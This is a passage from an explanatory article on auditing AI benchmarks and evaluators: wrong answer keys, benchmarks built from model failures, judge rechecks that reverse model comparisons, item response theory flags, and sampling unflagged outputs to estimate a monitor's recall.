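Scores also rose sharply on the two benchmarks where experts did not choose questions based on failures. On HLE-Physics, about 40% of the answers accepted after the audit would have to be wrong to bring the score back to 47%. That seems unlikely for questions whose answers are hard to guess.

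Other parts of the design leave more room for doubt. On the first four benchmarks, reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have influenced them. On CritPt, the official answers were unavailable, so a single expert derived the reference answer for each question, sometimes with AI tools. With these answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before anyone changed a question, so most of the rise came from the new answers and grading. Ansari and colleagues do cite a separate audit in which Anthropic corrected 31 CritPt questions and reported a score of 88.4% for a different model, Claude Fable 5.1.

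### A comparison that changed direction

Rechecking can also change which of two groups of models appears better. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, July 2026) compared three Qwen models with two DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics problems. DeepSeek was 7.9 points behind under a rule-based scorer. After a language-model judge rechecked some of the answers that the scorer had marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.0 points ahead (95% interval 2.1 to 10.3). With a panel of three judges, it was 6.9 points ahead.

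The recheck covered 93% of the DeepSeek outputs that the scorer had not accepted (70 of 75), but only 31% of Qwen's (24 of 77). Yang and Hou therefore caution that the reversal reflects which outputs the recheck covered as well as the judges' verdicts.

The uneven coverage matters less than it appears from these percentages. Of the 53 Qwen outputs that nobody rechecked, 49 had reached the length limit without giving a final answer, so they could not have been correct. Even if the other four were all correct, Qwen would gain only 0.9 points and DeepSeek would still be about 5 points ahead.

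Mistakes by the judge could matter more, because it had many more chances to credit DeepSeek wrongly. The 6-point lead would disappear if the judge had wrongly accepted about 18 of the 70 DeepSeek answers. That many mistakes is unlikely because all three judges classified 100 control answers perfectly, although Yang and Hou note that the controls did not cover every kind of disputed answer. More likely, most of the reversal occurred because the rule-based scorer rejected many right answers from DeepSeek. To confirm this, the researchers would also need to check some of the accepted answers from both groups.

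### Benchmarks built from failures

Some developers make new benchmarks difficult by building them from examples that current models get wrong. But a correct answer also looks like a failure when the label is wrong, so this process collects labelling mistakes along with hard examples.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Two research teams had already used human annotators to relabel its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could check the original labels. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong.

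These figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled images passed this filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. With stricter filters, a larger share of the images that passed had wrong labels. That share was 28% among images that a single classifier got wrong, and it rose by a factor of about 1.34 each time additional classifiers halved the number of remaining images.

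Only 11% of the 1,892 images were hard in the way a benchmark builder would want, meaning that they were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object that no classifier could identify. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something that the human relabellers also found in the picture.

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that the CLIP model could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed views. Guo found that 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. Correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. The errors therefore affected the benchmark's value as a measure of difficulty much more than its ranking of models.

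ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but Guo estimated that only 10% had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet. After the classifier had filtered the images, people selected those that clearly showed a single object. The classifier could also choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes during filtering, and Guo found that such filters collect fewer wrong labels.

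Humanity's Last Exam also accepted questions only if leading models of the time failed them. This may help explain why reviewers found faults in at least 86 of the 202 physics questions.

Failures still help an auditor find wrong labels. Reviewing only the 1,892 images would uncover about 1,120 wrong labels, far more than reviewing a random sample of that size. But ImageNet has roughly 5,400 wrong labels, so about four in five would remain.

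### Sampling the cases that passed

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases and weight each one. Hawkins and colleagues work through a made-up example with 3,000 specimens. The analyst uses a perfect test to check 200 specimens from each combination of results, then scales up each count.

| Index test | Older test | Specimens | Truly positive among 200 checked | Estimated positives |
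|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The index test detects 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 positives, for a sensitivity of 95.6%. This figure comes from applying Begg and Greenes's correction to pairs of results. Comparison with the older test alone gives 90%, and discrepant analysis would give 98.6%. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that these 800 checks are as precise as about 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens, because they concentrate on the less common pairs of results.

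The same method works for the benchmark with 100 wrong keys. After reviewing A's 260 failures, auditors could review a random 74 of the 740 questions it passed. They should find about two wrong keys, each representing ten among the 740, so A didn't deserve about 20 of its points. Subtracting them reduces A's score from 82.0% to the correct 80.0%. The auditors can use the same sample to correct B's score, because they know the right answer to every question they reviewed.

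#### Faults that an automatic flag misses

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, illustrate how much a low fault rate among unflagged items can matter. Item response theory comes from psychological testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel applied it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, the probability that a model matches the key is

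*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability approaches *c* for a very weak model and *d* for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, first with *d* fixed at 1 and then with *d* fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

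This method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That is about 710 faulty items among those flagged and about 550 among the other 18,290, so the method's recall, or sensitivity, is only about 56%. Allowing for rounding in the 3%, it could be anywhere from 53% to 61%.

The true recall may be lower. Checking every item by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models and label items as faulty. If those models share a mistake with the key, neither the flag nor GPT-5.4 is likely to reveal it. The analysis also excluded 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because these provide no information about relative ability.

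#### Checking accepted claims blind

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people check both the claims that a verifier accepted and those it rejected. One language model answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines, and a second, the verifier, compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. Reviewers examined all 606 claims that the verifier rejected in its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) were real errors, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest involved a different source or another version of the guideline.

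A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verifier's verdicts, since a reviewer who knows the verdict may be inclined to agree with it. Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. A hundred checks show that most accepted claims are right, but they leave the number of missed errors very uncertain.

#### How to divide a review budget

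Suppose an automatic monitor flags 1,000 of an AI system's 10,000 outputs. People review all the flagged outputs and confirm that 500 are faulty. They also read a random 200 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs and find 4 faulty ones. Each of the 200 represents 45 unflagged outputs, so an estimated 180 unflagged outputs are faulty. The monitor's estimated recall is 500/680, or 73.5%.

An exact 95% interval for the fault rate among unflagged outputs is about 0.55% to 5.0%, or roughly 50 to 450 faults, so recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 91%. If the reviewers had found no faults among the 200, the one-sided 95% upper bound would still be 1.5%, or about 134 faults, and recall could be as low as 79%.

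Reviewers' mistakes also matter when faults are rare. If they wrongly judge 1% of good outputs to be faulty, about 2 of the 4 faults in the sample would be false alarms, and recall would be about 85% instead of 73.5%. A second reviewer should check the few faults found in the unflagged sample, since each counts 45 times. A fault the first reviewer missed would also count 45 times, so the second reviewer should also check some of the outputs judged good.

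The same 1,200 reviews could measure recall more precisely. If people read a random 400 of the flagged outputs and 800 of the unflagged ones, and the fault rates stay the same, the margin of error falls from about 19 percentage points to 9, but they would find only about 216 faulty outputs instead of 504. A developer who mainly wants to fix faulty outputs should therefore review more of the flagged ones, while one who wants to know how many faults the monitor misses should review more of the unflagged ones.
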